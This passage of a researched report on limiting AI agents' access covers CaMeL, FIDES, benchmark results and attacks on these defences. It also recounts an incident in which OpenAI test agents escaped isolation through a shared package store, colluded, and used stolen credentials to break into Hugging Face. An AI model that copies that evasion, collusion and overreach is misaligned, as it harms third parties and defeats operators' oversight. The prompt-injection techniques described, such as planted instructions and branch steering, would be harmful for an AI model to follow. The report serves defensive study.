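In the second, less comforting example, a planted instruction leads the agent to request one private repository after another when it should be summarising issues. The price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the agent's budget does not cover a ninth repository. The owner then receives a single alert about 22 private repositories, which looks very odd for an issue summary. The ceiling stops the agent from publishing anything, but by then it has had access to eight private repositories that it had no reason to read, for between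 11 and 18 minutes each. As a need-to-know measure, the budget limits the damage but does not prevent it. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can take seconds, and recommend placing anything irreversible under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

### Needs that nobody can list in advance

The usual objection to all such schemes is that an agent discovers what it needs as it works. Someone repairing a build can't know which file is at fault before looking, and the answer to a question such as "what have we promised this customer?" might be anywhere in the company. The restriction achieves little if the operator guesses too broadly what the agent will need, but if the guess is too narrow, the agent fails or keeps asking for approval, and people soon approve everything.

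Parkinson and colleagues reply that the owner doesn't need a complete list. The owner sets the outer limits and the forbidden combinations, and the agent works within them. If the same need recurs, the system proposes adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides. Requests that exceed the budget go to the owner in a batch with an explanation, which should lead to better decisions than separate prompts would.

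Similar ideas for people go back at least to 2004, when JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, proposed charging intelligence staff in tokens for the risk of each access. Later designers worried that people would find the constant budgeting a burden or rush to spend leftover budget before it expired. A model can read a charge with every request without getting tired. But some of the human schemes relied on fear of an audit, which an agent does not have, so Parkinson and colleagues have a separate system enforce the budget whatever the agent does.

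This approach works well for limiting an agent's actions but less well for limiting what it learns. The owner in the example set an envelope of all 50 repositories because the agent might someday need any of them. An assistant that answers questions about a whole company would need an envelope nearly as wide as its user's permissions, so most of the restriction would come from the prices. Those prices could also show a hijacked agent which resources are sensitive, and an attacker could drain the budget to block legitimate work.

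The scheme also depends on every route to a resource passing through the system that issues permissions. A credential hidden inside a tool, or a misplaced token like the one Claude found, would bypass that system. Someone also has to label untrusted and sensitive sources correctly, since a wrong label could let a forbidden combination through.

Nobody has yet tested whether the whole scheme works. The examples come from a short simulation with illustrative numbers, and Parkinson and colleagues say that agents might ignore the prices or spend so little that they fail the task. The experiment with privilege notes on tools gives some reason to hope that agents would not ignore the prices, since the notes changed which tools agents chose, though often only for a while.

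For questions that span a whole company, an operator could release information in stages. The assistant might first receive only document titles and dates, then request the few documents that look relevant, with a check on each. Copilot's reply about Project Bunny resembles the first stage. Releasing information in stages would slow down answers, and a title can itself be confidential, but nobody would have to predict which documents are relevant.

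Once an agent has read both untrusted input and private data in a session, the ceiling prevents it from writing to any public place, even to publish code that its owner wants to release. The owner has to approve an exception or use a trusted process to clean the material and pass it to a new session. The system's record covers the session as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a particular sentence or line of code came from the private data.

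## CaMeL and FIDES: hiding data from the model that plans

Two research systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, track individual pieces of data, whereas a record that covers a whole session can only restrict everything the agent writes afterwards. They also split the agent so that the model that decides what to do does not have to read the data it handles. For example, it can forward a report without seeing its contents.

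Researchers built CaMeL and FIDES mainly to protect the planning model from prompt injection in the data. But a planner that never reads an email doesn't learn its contents, so the same designs can also restrict the planner to information it needs to know.

### One model plans, another reads

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic division in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, adds a program and an interpreter to run it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

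1. The planning model reads the request and writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out the tool calls and what to do with each result.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a name in an email, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns the requested value.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
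5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in an email can still make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing it before any software opened the email.

### Labels and how they combine

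FIDES uses information-flow labels, which record how secret or trustworthy data is and pass to everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two labels. The trust label marks data as trusted or untrusted. The secrecy label can either mark data as public or secret, or list the people who may read it.

A language model mixes its inputs in ways that nobody can trace reliably, so FIDES assumes that every input affected the output. If a model produces *z* from *x* and *y*, then:

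*z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a salary file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a memo, then only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. This is stricter than Copilot's rule, which gives new content the highest-priority label among its sources, because the combined list of permitted readers can be shorter than any of the original lists. The secrecy half follows Bell and LaPadula's model for classified files. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep working across many requests, traces the trust half to a later model by Biba, which bars untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy inputs.

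FIDES then has two tests for a tool call. An action with consequences, such as deleting a file, passes if the decision to call the tool and all the arguments are trusted. A call that sends data somewhere passes if:

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

The trust test stops a stranger's text from triggering the action. Under the secrecy test, a hijacked agent can still send a message, but only to people already entitled to the information in it. An operator can require both tests or accept either one. Accepting either lets users deliberately send private data to someone new, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision.

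### Variables the planner cannot see

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program in advance, while FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than that of the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. It can also read the contents itself, but then its whole context takes on the variable's label, and it can no longer call tools that require a trusted context.

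FIDES lets the planner learn a little about hidden data when a task requires it. The planner can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to pick from a fixed list, and then read only that answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any recent email asks for a meeting. The planner learns that there is a request, and the quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. A policy can accept this disclosure because a single yes or no cannot carry an attacker's instructions.

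In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data from the planner. Secret data from trusted sources still entered the planner's context, and the policies controlled where it could go next. The same mechanism could hide secrets too, but the published results do not measure how well an agent would work that way. The quarantined model reads whatever it is asked about, but it has no tools, so it cannot act on what it learns.

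### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the account number in Hartley Plumbing's latest email and pay its invoice for £480. CaMeL's planner might write this program:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Hartley Plumbing")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=480)
```

FIDES's planner would request the email and receive a name such as #email-1#. It would query the quarantined model for the account number, receive #account-1#, and give that name to the payment tool. FIDES replaces the name with the real number only when it makes the payment.

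| Component | What it sees in CaMeL | What it sees in FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The request and the tool descriptions | The same, plus variable names and any trusted details of the email |
| Quarantined model | The email and the question about it | The email and the question about it |
| Interpreter or policy engine | Every value, with its sources and permitted readers | Every value, with its trust and secrecy labels |
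| Payment tool | The account number and the amount | The account number and the amount |

The planner knows that the account number exists, where it is and how to use it, but not the number itself. Similarly, a credential vault lets an agent use a key without seeing it.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger, both systems show that instruction only to the quarantined model, which cannot send anything.

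A false account number is harder to stop, because the user asked the agent to pay the number in the email. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that refuses any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. It would block the fraud, but also the genuine invoice, since that number comes from an email too. FIDES's trust test, as stated above, would do the same. For their experiments, however, Costa and colleagues relaxed the test for payments and most other actions, so that it checked only the decision to call the tool and ignored the arguments. That version would allow both the genuine payment to Hartley Plumbing and a payment to a fraudster.

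Labels record where an account number came from but don't show whether it is correct. The operator could have the user confirm the account, or restrict the payment tool to accounts already saved for that supplier. Either would add a trusted source that the email's author does not control.

### The original results

Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. It also plants instructions in the material the agent reads and checks whether the agent carries them out. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

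Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an undefended agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. None succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following the instructions inside. A simpler defense, which asked the model at the start which tools it would need and removed the rest, let 20 attacks succeed.

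Policy checks also stopped every attack on an ordinary agent that hid no data from its model, but that agent could then complete far fewer tasks. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack, using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

| Setting | No defence | Policy checks only | FIDES, with hiding and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
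| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, the agent with checks alone completed 44%, and FIDES, which also hides data, completed 61%. Hiding data therefore recovered 17 of the 40 percentage points lost to the checks, because the checks still allow a planner to act if it has not read untrusted text.

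The result of zero successful attacks confirms only that the checks work when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues tried just one style of attack, and they labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An operator will not have a list of the fields that attacks use.

### Newer models and newer attacks

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models in a version of AgentDojo where a lead agent delegates to specialised ones. Each model faced 949 attack cases. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of that improvement came from older models. CaMeL cut the rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. Without CaMeL, the rate was only 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt their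 methods have had some success against every leading model in a large public competition.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the boundary between agents. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contains a planted instruction to send the same details to an outside email address. The lead agent's planner never sees this instruction, but its program pastes the summary, including the planted text, into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner follows the planted instruction and adds the email to its plan. The attack worked even though every agent was running CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the fault by making agents pass instructions and data separately, with labels attached to the data. After this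 change, no attack succeeded.

The loss of useful work was larger. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Separating the agents' messages reduced it by another 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. Stronger models seem better at writing a program for data they have not seen. These figures are for CaMeL with no security policies, so they measure only the effect of planning without seeing the data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

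*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. New attack cases succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. A rival defence called PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so there may have been as few as 40 cases, in which case CaMeL would have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

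In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to how defended and undefended agents are compared. A bank would not let an undefended agent work alone, even one that completes 84% of tasks in a benchmark, and a person would approve each important action. Yet defended agents receive no credit for a task if even one step needs approval. Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals, and the total number of approvals it needs.

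By that measure, basic label checks on an ordinary agent cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES with no approvals. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user vouches for a long email without reading it carefully, they give any instruction planted in it the same standing as their own instructions.

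### When the next step depends on hidden text

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks failed because the planner committed to a plan before seeing the data, and the data turned out to require a step it had not foreseen. An ordinary agent would have adjusted its plan. In other cases, a sub-agent could not find records for the requested machine or dates and returned similar ones. The program then used the wrong records because the planner, which had written the program, did not see them and could not catch the mistake.

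How much this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return. It did in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Many banking requests amount to "read this file and do what it says". A prompt injection also works by getting the agent to follow instructions in the data it reads, so FIDES blocks such requests by design. In the failing build, a log that names the faulty file would pose the same difficulty, because the agent has to read the log to know what to repair.

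Planners sometimes guess when data is hidden from them. One FIDES planner was asked to change the user's password if a recent payment looked suspicious. It could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password. Another could not read what any payment was for, but identified a New Year's gift because only one payment had been made on 1 January. This is a small example of inferring a withheld fact from permitted ones, which a later section examines.

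CaMeL helps enforce need-to-know because its planner writes the program without seeing the data. In the GitHub incident, a CaMeL planner would not have seen the search results, so the misplaced token could not have influenced its plan. To use someone else's token, it would have had to include a search for one in its program from the start, where a reviewer could see it.

The difficulty grows when an agent operates a computer through its screen, since every click depends on what the screen shows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. The resulting programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The branches also allow a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.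 An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can make the agent follow the branch that the planner wrote for real cookie notices, which takes it to the attacker's site. The attacker only chooses among the planner's existing instructions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that fixes in advance what each branch may do. The defence blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases.

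### Labels that spread, and labels that vanish

Under the combination rule, labels can only become more restrictive as an agent works. Each new document the agent reads may shorten the list of permitted readers or add an untrusted source. Christodorescu and colleagues call the end result "label explosion", where every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. They consider tracking information precisely through a language model an open problem.

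Hiding data in variables slows the spread of labels, because a variable's label enters the planner's context only when the planner opens the variable. Other researchers try to identify which inputs influenced an answer and drop the labels of the rest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information from each source an output contains. Both approaches would let agents do more, but the estimates can be wrong, and an attacker would look for those errors.

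Labels can also disappear too early. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES discards its labels when a run ends. If the agent saves a note based on a stranger's email, it can read the note the next day with no sign of where the information came from. MemLineage attaches the label to the stored note. *Flowsh* (2026) does something similar for files that an agent creates from the command line, and it holds back file changes until it has checked them against policy.

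### Leaks through what the agent does

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it to anyone. Suppose the user also tells the assistant to pay Hartley Plumbing today if the account holds more than £10,000, and otherwise to wait until Friday. The payment contains nothing secret, but a supplier who knew about the instruction could tell from the payment date whether the balance was above £10,000.

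FIDES controls where data goes, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still learn a little about secret data from the agent's choices. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret, which they judged too restrictive to be useful.

CaMeL tries to cover some of these cases. If a program sends an email only when the balance is high, the interpreter treats the sending as secret and refuses it. Garby and colleagues found a way round this. A program can set a variable called *rich* to true, then change it to false only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change, so it never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send an email whenever *rich* is true.

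They also found a leak in the ordinary software around CaMeL's interpreter, which tries again when a program fails. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about it. One such leak is tolerable, but the retries are not tracked. About 20 answers are enough to identify a six-digit code, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small programming language for agents. They proved, with a computer checking every step, that the language's labels hold for any program written in it. An agent built this way completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

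### Who writes the policies

For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues needed only three policies to cover 27 tools. That is encouraging, but tools with names like send_money have obvious purposes. Foerster and colleagues left policies out of their system because a mouse click has no fixed meaning, so no general rule can separate safe clicks from unsafe ones. Labeling data also takes work. FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although any of them may have forwarded it. Microsoft (2026) includes FIDES as an experimental feature in its software for building agents and leaves customers to choose the policies and labels.

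CaMeL can also waste effort because it checks each call only when the program reaches it. An agent might spend an hour investigating a security alert before the check shows that it needs approval to disconnect the affected machine. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before it runs and reports any path that would break a rule, so the planner can add the missing approval. It can also use a language model to turn a written request into formal rules. This saves labour, but it makes part of the system depend on a model's judgement when that part was designed not to.

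### Letting a model decide what to release

AgentSandbox keeps that dependence by having a model set the limits for every task. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a permanent agent that keeps the user's profile, including contact details, card numbers and preferences. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent, which deals with outside services and is deleted afterwards. The data minimiser, a language model instructed to enforce least privilege, sits between the two agents. It reads the request and decides which tools the temporary agent may use, within what limits, and the minimum it should receive from the profile. If the user is booking a trip to Paris, the temporary agent does not get the user's social security number, so a malicious hotel service cannot trick it into revealing the number.

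*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of minimisation, which limits what an agent receives, from CaMeL's tracking, which follows data after the agent has it. Minimisation interferes much less with the agent's work, because the temporary agent can read whatever it has been given and change its plan freely.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentSandbox completed 82.0% of tasks, against 83.8% for an undefended agent. FIDES, with the same model and its policy checks on, averaged about 50%. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against AgentSandbox and 44% of the time against the undefended agent, averaged over the four settings. Zhang and colleagues give 58.8% for the undefended rate, but that matches their average for tasks completed under attack, so it is probably a mistake.

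These results are for the whole system, which also includes a firewall and a response filter, so they provide little evidence of how well the data minimiser chooses data. AgentDojo counts hijacked actions, not unnecessary disclosures. In one published example, the user asks for total spending in March 2022, and a note on a transaction contains an instruction to pay a stranger's account. The undefended agent sends $50. AgentSandbox refuses because making payments is not part of the task, so the example shows it limiting what the agent does rather than what it learns.

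That limit would help less with the Hartley Plumbing invoice, where the task requires a payment. The temporary agent would read the email, including any planted instructions, and would already have permission to send money. The minimiser could cap the payment at £480, since the amount is in the request, but it could not specify the right account, because the account details are only in the email.

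## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: isolated agents that pooled what they found

AgentSandbox deletes each temporary agent after its task, which protects the user's data only if the agent cannot leave anything behind for others to find. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a service they could all reach. They used it to exchange messages and credentials, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

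The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model trained to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

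Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out that investigation over six days at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they warn that these agents made mistakes. The broad course of events is well supported, because OpenAI and Hugging Face also reconstructed it, but the accounts of individual agents' reasoning during the incident are less certain.

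### Separate sandboxes, one package store

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network connections separately. The agents still needed software packages, the ready-made components that programs are built from. OpenAI did not want the containers to contact public package sites, so it ran an internal store that fetched packages for them and kept copies. The store used Artifactory, a product from JFrog. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

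The sandboxes kept the agents' files separate, but all the agents shared the store. METR notes that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to hide one user's activity from another. An agent that looked through the stored copies could see what others had fetched, so it could tell that other agents were present before any agent had tried to send a message.

Bell and LaPadula's rules for classified files would have ruled out this arrangement. Suppose each task is its own need-to-know category. The store cannot belong to any category, because every agent has to read it. But an agent that has read material from task A may write only to places that include category A, which the store does not. So every agent may read the store, but none may write to it.

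A store that obeys this rule is harder to build than it sounds. When an agent requests a package that the store doesn't yet hold, the store fetches it and keeps a copy, which leaves a trace that others can see. METR found that agents could post messages on the main July board with only the permissions needed to install packages. To keep runs separate, an operator would have to give each run its own store, or fill a shared one in advance and prevent it from changing.

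### A note asking for a missing file

The trouble began in May, in training runs unrelated to the ExploitGym test. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet task that referred to documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. While looking for a way to finish, the agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, and accidentally left a file there.

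Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it put a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began to find such notes on 13 May and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared credential already let the agents write files, so they did not need to break into anything.

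These agents knew exactly what they lacked, unlike the staff at Oak Ridge. A person who knew a file was missing would normally tell a supervisor, but the agent asked its peers.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the exchange. One of its teams noticed activity on the message board around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. By then the agents had gained administrator access to the store and were sharing commands and credentials. On 4 July they generated so much traffic that the store went down.

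OpenAI rebuilt the store on 5 and 6 July, which erased the old messages. It also removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. The incident response leads did not yet recognise the significance of the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents had a board again, this time writing messages in folder names.

The shared credential had made the first board easy to build, but removing it did not prevent the second, because the agents still shared the store. Separate logins would have helped OpenAI see which run had written what, but they would have kept the runs apart only if the store had also shown each login different files.

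OpenAI also notes that the agents behind the new board ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier one. Its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Wiping the store deleted the messages, but it could not remove a habit learned in training. That habit probably isn't the whole explanation. METR found that the agent that started the main July board did not know of any other board. It had noticed traces of agents working in parallel, and it thought of asking them for help after concluding that its task was impossible.

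About ten hours after that board opened, a newly launched agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the first agent sent it a file of findings. The new agent therefore had hours of another agent's work soon after it arrived, although an operator who gives every session a fresh context expects a new agent to start without its predecessors' knowledge.

### Credentials for anyone who could use them

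On 9 July the agent that had started the board found a dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful but required its owner's approval. It asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next day another agent found 14 user tokens exposed in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the accounts, and posted them. METR's description of the same discovery mentions only two working credentials.

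OpenAI could not have withheld these tokens, because it did not own them and they were already public. A well-separated agent might still have found them, but the others would have had to find them for themselves. A rough calculation shows how much the board could change. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a usable token. On average, 1.2 agents will have one. If they share everything, all 1,200 will have a token whenever at least one agent succeeds, and the probability of that is:

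1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

The average number of agents with a token therefore rises from 1.2 to about 840. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, but the average would rise by a large factor for any small chance of success.

On 11 July, agents used exposed tokens and weaknesses in Hugging Face's software to obtain credentials for its production systems, the live computers that run its service, and posted these on the board as well. A separate run used one of the posted credentials to recover a pair of cloud storage keys, then reported on the board that the keys worked. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Another run read results that earlier agents had copied from Hugging Face's servers into a public dataset, so it learned private information without contacting those servers.

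These handovers undermine the usual way of limiting an agent's access. A run that can read the board can do whatever the most successful agent's credentials allow, even if its operator judged it harmless because it had no credentials and had shown no skill at stealing them. Handovers also make measurements of how often a model takes a stray key less reliable, since an agent that would never look for a key may still use one that a peer offers it. METR suggests that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings.

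Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. It had revoked the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. By 13 July some agents had noticed that their tokens no longer worked, and one posted a warning to the rest. Revoking a credential disables every copy at once, wherever agents have passed it, but Hugging Face could not revoke the four private code repositories that the agents had downloaded.

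On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service and alerted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. This match suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident and helped to identify the attackers.

### Guessing where the answers were

OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public statement that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions for their test. Nobody had told them to look there. In May, an agent had similarly reasoned that its training exercise might have come from the site.

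This inference was fairly easy, because AI researchers commonly publish datasets on Hugging Face and a model can know that from its training. OpenAI could keep the test's solutions out of the sandbox, but there was no document it could remove to stop an agent from guessing where to find them. The next section covers experiments on this kind of inference.

An agent's wrong guess can cause as much trouble as a right one. Some agents thought Hugging Face's systems might help run the programs they were supposed to attack, and one of them sent others to look for a connection. They found none, and METR could not establish why the agents had suspected one. It is also uncertain what most agents were looking for. OpenAI's first statement suggested they wanted solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked. If METR is right, an operator who had hidden only the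 solutions would have misjudged what the agents were looking for.

### Keys left by earlier runs

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. These files were in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The later agents used them to regain administrator access, although their model had been through different post-training, the stage after the initial training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

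Later agents could use what earlier ones had found without exchanging messages with them or running at the same time. Clearing each agent's context would not have prevented this, because the information remained in shared storage after the agents that put it there had finished. Separating runs therefore requires erasing shared storage between them, including unintended copies. It also requires replacing any key that an earlier run may have seen, because the operator cannot be sure of finding every copy.

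Agents also used cloud credentials they had obtained to read 956 secrets that day from a cloud service where OpenAI stored them. A service that gives secrets to any program with the right credentials protects them only while agents cannot get those credentials. Credential vaults are safer in this respect, but they also depend on keeping administrator access away from agents.

OpenAI considers this activity on its own systems separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But an alert about the activity on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the tests.

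### Whether ignorance provoked the searching

Withholding information might make an agent search for it. If so, a stricter sandbox could cause more of the behaviour it is meant to contain. The best evidence for this is which tasks the agents discussed. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

If *D* is the number of tasks discussed, the share of unsolved tasks that came up was 0.93*D* ÷ 198, and the share of the other 700 was 0.07*D* ÷ 700. Dividing the first by the second gives:

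(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The May incidents fit this pattern, since both agents turned to the package store after failing to get a file they needed. OpenAI's review of training also found that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken.

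But the agents with unsolved tasks also had more time to search, because an agent keeps working until it solves its task or its budget runs out. OpenAI had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its public products allow, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. Some of the factor of 47 could be due to how long each agent ran.

Training is another possible explanation. The research model had learned to persist and had sometimes been rewarded for finishing tasks in unintended ways. During one of the training runs that produced it, unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent but became more serious, as agents increasingly shared data they should not have. A model without this history might have given up at the same obstacle. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during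 ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The tasks were just as hard in those experiments, so failing at a task is not enough on its own to make an agent break out.

A task can also go unsolved for reasons other than missing information. The agent that wanted the protein file could have continued if someone had supplied it, but many ExploitGym tasks may have no valid solution because the flaw the agent is supposed to use cannot produce the required result. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that this is true of 30 to 40% of the target programs. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that remained unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or models completed some impossible tasks in ways the designers did not intend. Another document would not have helped an agent solve an impossible task,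 but it might have helped to tell the agent that the task could be impossible and that it was free to stop.

To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same tasks and budget, withhold a needed file from a random half of the runs, and compare how often the agents searched outside their task. A third group could be told that the file was withheld on purpose. Nobody has published such an experiment for this incident. Until someone does, an operator has reason to check for impossible tasks before a run and to give agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck. Both steps take little effort, and neither requires telling an agent any secrets.

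### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first cut off the channels the agents had used. On 20 July it disabled 311 sections of the package store that had served as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It blocked the research sandboxes' access to the store and later removed the store from that environment. It began to run all the sandboxes in small virtual machines, which isolate code from the host computer more strongly than containers do. At first it denied the sandboxes any outbound connections. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

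The lasting changes are meant to limit what a compromised run or service can reach. OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk runs may have no route to the internet, either directly or through another service, except a cached web service for specific jobs. Controls in the sandbox and separate controls in the surrounding computer cluster enforce these limits, and neither a run nor a compromised service should be able to change them. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach.

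This addresses the central mistake of treating each container as the boundary when the package store was part of the same environment. Removing the store would not have been enough without the limits on outbound traffic, because METR found that agents also exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. The cached web service remains a concern because agents used an earlier version of it to write to Hugging Face in May, and any service that several runs can alter and read could carry messages between them.

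OpenAI's published changes give less detail about credentials. The company removed the shared credential before the break-in and then removed the store that accepted it. But if another shared service replaces the store, each run will need a credential that identifies that run, gives access only to its own area and expires when the run ends. Otherwise, a credential posted by one agent could still work for another.

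Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI has moved towards this view. It explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem but now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. It is changing its training accordingly and now lists unauthorised coordination between runs among the behaviours that should trigger an emergency response.

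OpenAI acknowledged in July that the first strict controls came "at the cost of research velocity", but it has not said how much they slowed research. An agent that cannot install a package or open a web page will also fail at tasks that need one. If blocked tasks like these do encourage agents to probe their surroundings, tighter limits will lead to more probing unless OpenAI also removes the tasks that the limits make impossible.

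### Whether ordinary teams of agents keep secrets apart

Few companies will run thousands of persistent hacking agents with their safeguards off, but many already use small teams of agents that are supposed to communicate. Each agent should still receive only the information it needs for its part of the work. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested whether agents' access is limited in this way.

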